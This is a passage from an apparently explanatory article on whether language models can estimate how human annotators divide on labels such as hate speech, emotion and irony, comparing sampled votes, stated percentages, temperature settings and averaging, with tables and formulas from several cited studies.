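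The 120 settings reuse the same items and a handful of models, so they are far fewer than 120 independent tests, and a win rate counts a tiny advantage the same as a large one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may behave differently. The effect of model size in the study is only weak evidence of how. Larger models had better stated-distribution F1 in 86.7% of settings, but smaller errors on HighVar items in only 56.7%. If newer models follow the same pattern, they have improved more at naming the majority label than at estimating percentages when annotators are closely divided.

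### The question changed along with the method

Ni and colleagues ask the model for the majority label in one setting and for a percentage in the other. The prompts therefore differ between the paired settings, although the paper describes the settings as differing only in how the model expresses a distribution.

As with the lake post, a model that knew every human split exactly would still give the majority label ten times out of ten. On a three-to-two split, its vote share would be off by 0.4. HighVar items in the emotion tasks are three-to-two splits, so most of Llama's error of 0.446 to 0.495 on them could come simply from asking for the majority label. The perfect model's VarCorr would be undefined because its votes never vary.

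It would be fairer to ask the model to label each item as one randomly chosen annotator might, sample that answer repeatedly, and compare the vote shares with the stated percentages. Ni and colleagues didn't test this, so their results can't show whether sampling is a poor way to estimate disagreement or whether they sampled the answer to the wrong question. Earlier researchers had also disagreed about which method gives better estimates.

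The F1 result has a similar weakness. Sampling may have predicted the majority label better because ten votes are more reliable than one, or because the prompt asked for that label. A single answer to the majority prompt would have helped separate these explanations, but the study doesn't report one.

The warning to developers holds despite this objection. Someone who wants the best majority label will naturally ask for it, sample several answers and keep the most common one, which is the procedure Ni and colleagues tested. The resulting vote shares are a bad guide to how people divide, whichever part of the procedure causes this. Asking for a percentage also takes only one answer instead of ten.

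### A constant guess of 50%

The stated percentages can be more accurate than the sampled votes and still be inaccurate. A program that always answers 50%, without reading the item, would be off by at most 1/6 (about 0.167) on HighVar items, because their minority share is between 1/3 and 1/2. An all-or-nothing answer on these items is off by at least 1/3, and by as much as 2/3 when it picks the less common label.

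In their full results, Ni and colleagues report 150 HighVar scores for stated percentages, covering every model, task, reasoning setup and prompt. Only five are below 0.167, and the lowest is 0.156. All five are from the emotion tasks, where an item can be HighVar only if its five raters split three to two, and the constant guess is off by just 0.10. The program that never reads the item would therefore have beaten all 150 scores, but Ni and colleagues don't include it as a baseline.

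The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the constant guess relies on every HighVar item being contested. The same guess would do badly on ordinary hate-speech data, where annotators agree that many posts are harmless. It also cannot rank items by how much they divide people, which the stated percentages do to some extent. A developer could reasonably use stated percentages to choose posts for human review, but should be wary of recording "62% hateful" in a dataset as a measurement.

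A model can also improve its HighVar score by hedging. Ni and colleagues trained two small language models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict annotators' shares from 2,000 labelled items per dataset, or 1,250 for HelpSteer2. ModernBERT's HighVar score on chatbot preferences was 0.094, far better than that of any of the large models. Yet its VarCorr on the Random items from the same dataset was 0.003, so it had learned almost nothing about which answers divide people. It had probably learned to predict a nearly even split for every item.

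Training on human labels worked much better elsewhere. On Random hate-speech posts, DeBERTa reached a VarCorr of 0.554 and a DistAlign of 0.115, compared with 0.461 and 0.135 for the best large-model results on each measure. Both small models also beat the large ones on the Random emotion tasks. But the small models needed thousands of items with several human labels each, which developers who turn to a language model for labels usually don't have.

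The human shares are rough estimates. Ni and colleagues assume that the annotators on each item represent the wider population, but most items have only four or five annotators. If 80% of a population would call a post hateful, five people drawn at random would split three to two about a quarter of the time. Some HighVar items must therefore look more contested than they are. A model that correctly stated 80% for such a post would be given an error of at least 0.2, while the constant guess would be given an error of only 0.1. More annotators per item would probably narrow the gap between the models and the constant guess, but these data can't show by how much.

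### Chain of thought and RLVR training

A chain of thought could help a model identify a second reading of a post, or lead it to settle on a single reading. With stated percentages, the RLHF models did better with a chain of thought than without one in 64% of 50 settings on VarCorr, and on DistAlign in 72% for Random items and 70% for HighVar items.

However, the HighVar benefit came almost entirely from prompts without examples. In the individual scores, chain of thought reduced the error in 24 of 25 settings without examples but only 11 of 25 with them. Adding examples improved estimates on Random hate-speech posts but made them worse on chatbot preferences.

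RLVR models won only 18% of 50 comparisons with RLHF models on HighVar items. Ni and colleagues conclude that lengthy reasoning in RLVR models can significantly harm predictions of disagreement. Making these models reason for longer, by substituting "Wait" for the marker that ends their reasoning, rarely made a significant difference.

The individual scores reproduce the 18% figure only if a win means that an RLVR model beat the RLHF model both with and without chain of thought. Three equally good methods would each win about a third of such comparisons, so 18% is low, but less so than it would be in a comparison between two. The separate comparisons are more informative. On HighVar items, the RLVR models had smaller errors than RLHF models *with* chain of thought in 11 of 50 settings, and smaller errors than RLHF models *without* it in 25 of 50. RLVR models were therefore no worse than RLHF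 models that didn't reason, but they didn't get the improvement that RLHF models got from reasoning.

On Random items, the RLVR models beat both RLHF setups on DistAlign in 62% of settings, perhaps because annotators agree on many of these items, so a confident prediction is usually close.

There is a plausible reason why RLVR might discourage divided answers. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and maximizing it can push most of a model's probability onto a single output. Suppose developers trained a model this way on the lake post, scoring each answer against the label of a randomly chosen annotator. If the model answers "hateful" with probability *q*, its average reward is

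$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

A model that matches the annotators, with *q* = 0.6, earns a reward of 0.52, while one that always answers "hateful" earns 0.60. The reward therefore favours the hard label even though the annotators who supply it disagree. In practice, developers mostly use RLVR on mathematics and code, so any effect on hate-speech labels would have to carry over from those tasks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that in mathematics and code, a reward for correctness gives a model no information about how confident it should be.

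Ni and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 (RLVR) and DeepSeek-V3 (RLHF) produced for 40 Gab posts on which the two diverged most. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines, on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's covered how people from different backgrounds might react. One post mocked "the left" for panicking over a Supreme Court retirement, without using slurs or profanity. R1 typically predicted that nobody would call such posts hateful, while V3's reasoning was more likely to include the argument that people on the left could find them offensive.

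V3's predictions showed more disagreement than R1's in 87.5% of the cases, but sometimes for poor reasons. Capital letters and exclamation marks raised its scores. For a post reading "DEFEND EUROPA", which no annotator called hateful, R1 predicted 30% and the RLHF model with chain of thought predicted 60%. Another post insulted Muslims through misspellings and puns, and 75% of annotators called it hateful. R1 predicted 70% and the RLHF model 30%. Predicting disagreement for superficial reasons would still improve a HighVar score, since every item in that set is contested. The researchers also chose posts where the models differed most, so these results don't describe the models' behaviour in general.

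Comparing these models doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR either. Four of the five RLVR models never went through RLVR. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing models on 800,000 examples, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes this as transferring R1's outputs to other models instead of running reinforcement learning on them. Tulu 3.1, which represents RLHF at the smallest size, finished its training with a round of RLVR, according to the model table in Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct*. The prompts also differed. For hate speech, the RLHF model's chain-of-thought prompt includes an instruction to reason about how clear or ambiguous the post is, and the RLVR models' prompt doesn't. The results therefore compare models that reason in the style of R1 with ordinary chat models, and don't show which part of the training or prompting produced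 the difference.

With sampled votes, the RLVR models looked better. Among models of 14 to 70 billion parameters, their HighVar vote shares were closer to people's in 25 of 30 comparisons with RLHF models using chain of thought. Long reasoning may give a model more chances to reach a different conclusion each time. The improvement was usually small, though, and the errors stayed between 0.29 and 0.45, well above those of the constant guess.

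A later experiment by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, further complicates the case against reasoning. They gave seven reasoning models natural language inference items that had 100 human labels each. They measured the probability each model assigned to each possible answer before and after it reasoned, without sampling votes or asking for percentages. Reasoning brought these probabilities closer to the shares of human labels in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. Both of the models that Ni and colleagues had also tested improved on all three datasets.

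Chen and colleagues then fed one model's reasoning to another. On one of the datasets, the borrowed reasoning accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy. It accounted for only 8.7% of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched people's, while the model reading it accounted for 83.3%. The reasoning largely determined which answer the model ranked first, and had much less influence on how it divided the remaining probability. This makes it unlikely that reasoning always moves a model further from the human split. It doesn't contradict the HighVar result, because Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself before reasoning, not with an RLHF counterpart.

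Reinforcement learning need not erase disagreement if the reward changes. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for matching its expressed uncertainty to the annotators' split. A confident answer gets a higher reward when annotators agree than when they disagree. On the lake post, a model trained this way would do best by reporting close to 60%. Its developers would first need several human labels for every training item.

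## Emotion labels: does a higher temperature bring the disagreement back?

Raising the temperature is much cheaper than collecting human labels and retraining a model, because a developer only has to change one setting. Suppose a model must choose between two labels and gives the first a probability *p* at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature *T* raises the odds of that label to the power 1/*T*:

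$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the label probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures raise the probability of the more likely label, until at 0 the model always chooses it. Higher temperatures bring the two labels' probabilities closer to equal.

| Probability at *T* = 1 | At *T* = 0.7 | At *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
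| 0.999 | 0.99995 | 0.97 |

Raising the temperature lowers a probability of 0.90 substantially but barely changes one of 0.999. Lowering 0.999 to the lake post's 60% would take a temperature of about 17. That temperature would also produce 60% for a post that everyone finds hateful, if the model started at 0.999 there too.

The formula never moves a probability across 50%, so a model that favours the label most people reject will favour it at every temperature. A model that already matched the annotators at 60% would match them less closely at any temperature other than 1. The lake post's split can disappear in the question, the sampling or the vote, and temperature affects only the sampling.

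### When the model reasons first

The formula describes a single choice between labels. If the model writes a chain of thought first, temperature also changes which reasoning it writes, and the probability of a label becomes an average over every possible chain *z*:

$$P_T(\text{hateful}) = \sum_z P_T(z)\,P_T(\text{hateful} \mid z)$$

Suppose a model can begin its reasoning about the lake post with one of five words, and the first word determines the rest of its response. One word, with probability 0.6, leads to "hateful". The other four, with probability 0.1 each, lead to "not hateful". At temperature 2, the share of "hateful" answers falls to 38%, while the two-label formula predicts 55%. The majority label flips because four of the five opening words lead to "not hateful". At temperature 0.7, the share is 76%, while the formula predicts 64%.

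*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that, for low temperatures, adjusting each word's probability is not the same as raising the probability of a whole answer to a power. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that the two differ because temperature sampling rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 at every step, whereas the power rule rescales them once, over complete answers.

Temperature may have little effect on the label once the model has written its reasoning. In their experiments with borrowed reasoning, Chen and colleagues also cut the reasoning into ten parts. On one dataset, the first eight parts explained 38% of the variation in accuracy, the first nine explained 65%, and all ten explained nearly all of it, probably because reasoning often ends by stating its conclusion. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that answer questions about images, though it depended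 on training. On easy yes-or-no questions, one model's answer was almost fixed once it had finished reasoning, while another's was not.

### Four models and 28 emotion labels

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of temperature without a written chain of thought. They used 2,000 comments from GoEmotions, keeping all 28 labels, which Ni and colleagues had reduced to yes-or-no questions. They also used 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, where people rate emotion on numerical scales. Four models answered ten times for each text at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, giving 640,000 answers in total. Because no temperature exceeded 1, the study tests whether a model's own probabilities match people better than a narrowed version of them, but not the effect of making answers more varied than those probabilities imply.

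Their main measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the human shares *p* and the model's shares *q*:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{m_k}, \qquad m_k = \frac{p_k+q_k}{2}$$

The sums run over the labels *k*. The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. The second measure uses entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which is 0 when every answer is the same and grows as answers spread over more labels. The entropy correlation compares two rankings of the comments, one by human entropy and one by model entropy. It is high when comments with more varied human labels also have more varied model labels.

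The two measures can give opposite results. In an invented example, people split 60/40 between amusement and annoyance, which gives an entropy of 0.97.

| Model's answers | Divergence from people | Model's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% amusement, 40% annoyance | 0 | 0.97 |
| 100% amusement | 0.24 | 0 |
| 60% amusement, 40% joy | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 100% joy | 1 | 0 |

The labels from the model in the third row vary exactly as much as people's do, but they are further from people's labels than those of the model that always answers "amusement", because the variety is on the wrong label.

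Each cell below gives the average divergence first, then the entropy correlation.

| Model | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.575 / 0.216 | 0.573 / 0.213 | 0.559 / 0.219 | 0.554 / 0.209 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.624 / 0.146 | 0.609 / 0.179 | 0.588 / 0.197 | 0.576 / 0.207 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.636 / 0.161 | 0.610 / 0.189 | 0.592 / 0.222 | 0.568 / 0.203 |
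| Qwen3-8B | 0.547 / 0.114 | 0.471 / 0.209 | 0.457 / 0.211 | 0.454 / 0.210 |

Higher temperatures brought every model slightly closer to people. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the divergence by 4% for GPT-5.4-mini and 17% for Qwen, and most of Qwen's improvement came between 0 and 0.3. The entropy correlations levelled off at about 0.2. Higher temperatures therefore recovered a little of the spread in human labels, but hardly improved the models' ability to identify the comments that divide people.

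Pooling all 40 answers gave divergences from 0.453 for Qwen to 0.587 for Claude Haiku, and entropy correlations between 0.204 and 0.235. RoBERTa, a small language model, had a divergence of 0.299 and a correlation of 0.471 after fine-tuning on GoEmotions. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because Inoshita and colleagues drew their comments from the whole dataset and don't report excluding those used to train it.

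The human shares are also a rough target, since only three to five people labelled each comment, choosing from 28 categories. If a population divides 60/40 between two emotions, a model that output this exact split would still have an average divergence of about 0.09 from three randomly chosen raters. More categories would usually raise that figure. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that estimates of how polarized annotators are keep improving noticeably up to about 20 annotators per item. A score of 0 is therefore unrealistic, but noise in the human labels can't explain why RoBERTa did so much better against the same raters.

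### Why answers at temperature 0 still have entropy

Ten answers at temperature 0 should be identical. If each contained one label, every comment would have an entropy of zero and the correlation would be undefined. But the table lists correlations from 0.114 to 0.216.

The prompt's instruction to "select ALL that apply" explains most of this, because it lets one answer list both amusement and joy. A list of two labels has an entropy of 1 even if the model repeats it ten times. The published differences between model and human rates, summed across all 28 categories, show that GPT-5.4-mini chose about 0.6 more labels per answer than humans did, Claude Haiku 0.8, Llama 1.0 and Qwen only 0.1. Qwen also had the weakest correlation at temperature 0, as one would expect if multi-label lists produce the correlation.

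Temperature 0 is not perfectly repeatable either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature 0 included 80 different versions. The number of requests a server handles together can change the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. But all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than a typical list of emotions. Rounding could still tip a near-tie between two labels, but it probably accounts for little of the entropy.

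At temperature 0, then, the entropy mostly measures how many emotions a model lists. That is a poor measure of disagreement, because annotators can all agree that a comment expresses both gratitude and relief. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was no higher at temperature 1 than at 0, so sampling seems to have added no information about disagreement beyond what was already in its lists.

### The wrong emotions

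Even when all the annotators chose the same emotion, so there was no disagreement to recover, the language models' average divergence was between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Some of this comes from the language models' longer lists. If everyone chose amusement and a model always listed amusement and joy, the score would be 0.31. The rest comes from labels that people didn't choose. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and Llama overused disapproval by 16 to 27 percentage points, and Qwen overused neutral by 16 points.

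The models did best on emotions that people tend to name outright. The correlation between model and human shares across comments ranged from 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, depending on the model, and from 0.51 to 0.66 for love. It was only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and 0.06 to 0.18 for realization, which often depend on what the writer meant in context. Inoshita and colleagues scored each emotion on how directly its vocabulary signals it, as "thank" does for gratitude. These scores correlated at 0.51 with how well the models did.

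EmoBank showed a similar pattern, although the main results there concern average ratings rather than disagreement. All four models predicted a sentence's pleasantness better than its excitement or the sense of control it conveyed. Qwen kept its ratings near the middle of the scale, which gave it the smallest average error but the weakest correlations with people's ratings. The constant guess of 50% on closely divided items likewise improved the score without identifying what people felt.

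### Correcting the shares with human labels

A developer who has some human labels can use them to adjust the model's shares. Inoshita and colleagues tested three corrections on the pooled answers, each time learning from 1,600 comments and applying the result to the other 400. Temperature scaling finds the single temperature that best fits the human shares. Bias correction subtracts each emotion's average excess over the human share, such as the surplus of disapproval. Isotonic regression learns a separate curve for each emotion, which might convert a model share of 60% for disapproval into 20%. The curve never slopes downwards, so a higher model share never becomes a lower estimate.

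| Average divergence | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Even when chosen using human labels, a single temperature reduced the divergence by only 1% to 4%. This is the study's most direct evidence that too little spread was not the main problem. Adjusting each emotion's share separately helped more. Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models, but it made Qwen's results worse. Even for the models that improved, about a third of the comments did not. No corrected model came near RoBERTa's divergence of 0.299, so a developer with thousands of labelled comments would do better to train a small classifier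 on them.

### Higher temperatures and other questions

Brousse and Radpour had people and Llama 3.3 70B rate ability from sentences with "even" and "only". For a subset of the sentences, they drew 20 answers from the model at each temperature from 0 to 2, with the rating scale in its usual order and reversed. The ratings stayed highly stable throughout. The two-label formula implies that if two ratings compete, 20 samples at temperature 2 will all agree more than half the time only if the leading rating has a probability of about 0.999 or more at temperature 1.

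Raising the temperature can have a large effect on other models, but the answers it adds may not be ones that people give. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, compared the first word that came to mind for 100 people with 100 answers from each of three models, using 490 English prompt words. For "beach", 47% of people said "sand". At temperature 1, Mistral gave "sand" in 49% of its answers and Qwen in all of them. In the table, typicality measures how popular a respondent's answers are among people, in standard deviations above the average human answer.

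| Respondent | Different answers per word | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B, *T* = 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.62 |
| Mistral 7B, *T* = 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 32B, *T* = 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.60 |
| Qwen 32B, *T* = 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

Mistral's answers were almost as varied as people's because it gave many answers that few or no people gave. Qwen kept giving the popular answers, and nearly always the same one for each word. Neither model matched people on both measures at any temperature tested.

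Qwen behaved differently in a study of emotional expression. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models to answer as people from the United States, Mexico or Chile and rate how strongly they would show an emotion, from 1 to 6. They compared the ratings with those of 598 real people. For most models, raising the temperature made little difference to the spread of ratings. Qwen's ratings spread out much more widely when it answered as Americans, but its agreement with the human study's findings across all personas fell from 4 to 1 on a scale from −9 to 9.

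Raising the temperature also had practical limits. At temperature 2, Qwen wrote gibberish. At 1.5, the models with downloadable weights broke the required format so often that more than 70% of answers were unusable. One OpenAI reasoning model accepted only its default temperature.

Raising the temperature helped more in other experiments. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a higher temperature spread out a Qwen model's answers in a business decision experiment and brought them closer to people's, although the comparison covers only answers the model completed. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that low temperatures made models give the same answer every time to several survey questions, and that higher temperatures substantially reduced the problem. Its final setting was 0.9, partly to limit invalid answers. Avoiding very low temperatures is therefore sensible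 for anyone who wants vote shares, but how much variety a given setting produces depends heavily on the model.

In *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments for comparing models with people, GPT-5.2's repeated answers at temperature 1 had 72% of the human variability, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. The prompt told each model that it was a participant in the experiment, whereas Ni and colleagues had asked for the majority label, which is the main objection to their sampled votes. Stated distributions still did better than sampling. For Gemini on text experiments, the median divergence was 0.11 when the model stated how people would answer and 0.29 when the researchers sampled it ten times. Some of that gap is probably because ten samples give only a rough picture of answers on a 100-point scale.

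A higher temperature can make a model's less likely labels appear more often, but it cannot add the reasons that lead people to choose them. Inoshita and colleagues give the example of a sarcastic comment that one person labels as amusement, another as annoyance and a third as neutral. These people may have heard the tone differently or had different experiences with the kind of remark the comment mocks. Raising the temperature increases the share of every unlikely label by the same rule, whether or not anyone would defend it. If a developer turns up the temperature until the model splits 60/40 between amusement and annoyance, they still need labels from people to check whether that split is right.

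## Opinion surveys and irony: asking for a distribution and averaging the answers

Repeated sampling can preserve disagreement if each answer describes how opinion is divided, such as "60% ironic, 40% not". A developer can then average ten answers instead of voting on them, which keeps the minority's share. The accuracy of that average depends on how well the model can describe real people's opinions. Researchers have tested this mainly with opinion surveys, because large numbers of people have already answered the questions.

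### Three ways to express a distribution

Much of the later work builds on a comparison by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. Their models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, are now outdated. They asked each model how a group of people would answer multiple-choice questions, and obtained its estimate in three ways:

- **Token probabilities:** the model answers with one letter, and the researchers read off the probability it assigned to each possible letter. Endless sampling at temperature 1 would produce the same distribution.
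- **A sequence:** the model writes 30 letters in a row, as if 30 members of the group had answered.
- **Stated percentages:** the model writes the share of the group that would choose each option.

A test with a biased coin shows how much the method matters. Meister and colleagues told the model the coin's probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip, a task that requires no knowledge of people. The token probabilities for heads and tails were often far from the probability in the prompt, but the 30-flip sequences and the percentages the model stated were much closer. A sequence probably helps because the model can take its earlier flips into account, which it cannot do across separate samples.

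The researchers then used 100 contentious questions from US polls, 100 from international surveys, and 235 books that 346 people had rated by how likely they were to read them. The models answered for groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country. The score is the total variation distance between the human shares $y_k$ and the model's shares $\hat{y}_k$:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |y_k - \hat{y}_k|$$

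This is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions identical, so 0 is a perfect match.

| Estimate | Average distance from people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4, sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| GPT-4, token probabilities | 0.550 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.363 |
| Everything on the most popular answer | 0.712 |

GPT-4's token probabilities were less accurate than a guess that ignores the question and gives every answer an equal share, while its stated percentages were clearly more accurate. Adjusting the temperature of the token probabilities brought GPT-4's score to 0.273 (lower is better), but improved Llama 3 70B's only from 0.495 to 0.469.

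The last figure in the table, 0.712, looks too high. If an estimate puts everything on the most popular answer, its distance is the share of people who chose something else, so 0.712 would mean that the top answer averaged only 29% support. On a four-option question with a top share of 29%, an estimate of equal shares could be off by at most 0.12, which is hard to reconcile with 0.363. Meister and colleagues may have left out the factor of ½ for this baseline, which would make the true figure about 0.36. Even at 0.36, a correct hard label would describe the group no better than equal shares.

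Meister and colleagues use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the difference between describing a distribution and producing answers from it. They measure it as how much more error the 30-letter sequence has than the stated percentages. The gap was 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Some of this extra error is unavoidable, because even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. They advise having the model state the percentages and letting ordinary software do the random drawing. For the lake post, the model would write "60% hateful", and a random number generator could produce individual labels if needed.

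This comparison is fairer than the one by Ni and colleagues, who asked for the majority label when they sampled. Meister and colleagues asked for the group's answers in all three cases, although a request to "simulate an answer from a group of Democrats" could still suggest the group's most typical answer.

### Newer models, and some that reverse the pattern

Recent models show the same gap on many tasks. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared stated distributions with simulated ones on nine tasks based on economic games and a personality survey. They got a stated distribution by asking a model a single question about the whole population, and a simulated one by prompting it repeatedly for one person's choice and pooling the answers. Their error measure, the Wasserstein distance, depends on how many predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones and how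 far, so predicting $40 when people give $50 is a smaller error than predicting $0. The table gives the error for the stated distribution first, then for the simulated one.

| Model | First moves in games | Survey answers, from demographics | Survey answers, from the person's other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.36 / 21.3 | 0.41 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.85 / 26.7 | 0.36 / 0.73 | 0.39 / 0.34 |
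| GPT 5.6 Sol | 6.54 / 24.9 | 0.39 / 0.88 | 0.45 / 0.40 |
| Centaur-70B | 32.31 / 16.9 | 0.78 / 0.43 | 0.87 / 0.49 |

In the first column, every run of a game used the same instructions, so the model was in effect one respondent answering repeatedly. In one of these games, the player decides how much of $100 to give to somebody else. All nine proprietary models had the same simulated error, 25.8, as would happen if they all gave the same amount almost every time.

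Centaur-70B, trained on data from psychology experiments, did better with simulated distributions than with stated ones on all nine tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the standard deviation of its simulated answers was 93% of people's, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained on behavioural data generally do better when simulating, but their scores show this clearly only for Centaur. The other three such models they tested both ways did better with stated distributions in 14 of 27 comparisons.

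General-purpose models also reverse the pattern on some tasks. When the prompt for each simulated person contained only demographics, all 13 general-purpose models did better by stating the distribution than by simulating people. When the prompt contained that person's other survey answers, 12 of the 13 did better by simulating, though usually by a small margin. Eleven of the 13 also did better by simulating when they guessed people's ages from personality scores.

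This is probably because each prompt describes a different real person in detail, so much of the variety comes from the people and not from the model's sampling. Demographics evidently provide too little variety, as Suchecki and Florès also found with their survey personas. This suggests that repeated sampling could work much better for annotation if the prompt for each sample included a different annotator's past labels.

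### Averaging ten predicted soft labels

Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, applied repeated sampling directly to annotator disagreement. LeWiDi, short for Learning With Disagreement, is a shared task, a competition in which research teams work on the same data. The 2025 edition had four datasets:

- Sarcasm: replies in short conversations, which four or six people rated from 1 to 6.
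- Irony: replies on Twitter and Reddit, which between 2 and 21 people labelled ironic or not.
- Paraphrase: pairs of questions, which four people rated from −5 to 5 for how strongly one restates the other.
- Inference: the VariErr NLI pairs that Weber-Genzel and colleagues built.

In one part of the competition, teams predicted the soft label for each item. Ruiz and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3-32B to guess the distribution of human labels and to consider the perspectives that different annotators might have. They did this ten times per item and averaged the results, without training the model on the competition data. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

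| Method | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Irony | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's average soft label, for every item | 1.14 | 2.89 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| One prediction | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Average of ten predictions | 0.91 | 1.78 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Averaging reduced the error by about 8% to 9% on each dataset. The direction of this result is no surprise, because it follows from the triangle inequality. If *h* is the human share for a label and $p^{(n)}$ is the share in the *n*th of *N* predictions, then

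$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p^{(n)} - h\right| \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|p^{(n)} - h\right|$$

The left side is the error of the average prediction, and the right side is the average error of the individual predictions. The competition's distances sum absolute differences of this kind (between cumulative shares, for rating scales), so the error of the averaged prediction can't be larger than the expected error of one of the ten predictions picked at random.

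Averaging predictions reduces the error when they fall on both sides of the human share. If 60% of people call a reply ironic and two predictions are 40% and 80%, each is off by 20 points, but their average is exactly right. Predictions of 80% and 90% are off by 20 and 30 points, and their average of 85% is off by 25, which is just the average of the two errors.

Averaging also flattens the distribution only when the predictions differ. If all ten put 90% on one label, so does the average. When Ruiz and colleagues blended each single prediction with equal shares for every label, the predictions became more spread out but no more accurate. Similarly, a higher temperature can make answers more varied without producing the ones people give.

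### The same ten answers, combined in three ways

In the other part of the competition, teams predicted the label that each annotator gave. Qwen received background information about the annotators, such as age and nationality, and returned a list with one label per person. Ruiz and colleagues again drew ten lists, but took a majority vote separately for each annotator.

An invented example shows why this vote can preserve disagreement. Five people, Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve, judge whether a reply is ironic. A model predicts all five labels ten times:

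| People predicted to answer "ironic" | Number of answers | Share "ironic" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben, Cleo | 3 | 60% | Ironic |
| Ada, Ben, Dan | 2 | 60% | Ironic |
| Ada, Cleo, Eve | 2 | 60% | Ironic |
| Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan | 1 | 80% | Ironic |
| Ada, Ben | 1 | 40% | Not ironic |
| Ben, Cleo | 1 | 40% | Not ironic |

A developer could combine these ten answers in any of three ways:

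1. **Average the shares.** Three 60s, two 60s, two 60s, an 80 and two 40s average to 58% ironic.
2. **Vote for each annotator.** "Ironic" gets nine votes out of ten for Ada, eight for Ben, seven for Cleo, three for Dan and two for Eve. The result is "ironic" for the first three people and "not ironic" for the other two, a 60/40 split.
3. **Vote for the item.** Eight answers have an "ironic" majority and two don't, so the item's label is "ironic", and nothing remains of the split.

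Taking a separate vote for each annotator removes the variation in the model's answers for Dan but keeps the difference between his predicted label and Ada's. It preserves disagreement only if the model predicts different labels for different people. If "ironic" had won six votes out of ten for every annotator, the second method would have predicted "ironic" for all five, while the average would still have been 60%.

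A correct split can also hide mistakes about individuals. Suppose Ada, Ben and Dan actually found the reply ironic. The vote for each annotator gives the right overall split but is wrong about Cleo and Dan.

In the experiment, voting for each annotator reduced the error rate from 43% to 40% on irony and from 32% to 30% on inference. The average error, as a fraction of the rating scale, fell from 0.24 to 0.23 on sarcasm and stayed at 0.25 on paraphrase. Always predicting each annotator's most frequent label, a much simpler method, did better on two datasets, with an error rate of 30% on irony and an average error of 0.21 on sarcasm. This baseline has a slight advantage because Ruiz and colleagues scored it on the same items they used to find each person's most frequent label. Even so, knowing how often somebody answers "ironic" was more useful than a language model's guess from their age and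 nationality, which fits the pattern in Huang and colleagues' survey tasks.

### Why picking the best-reasoned answer failed

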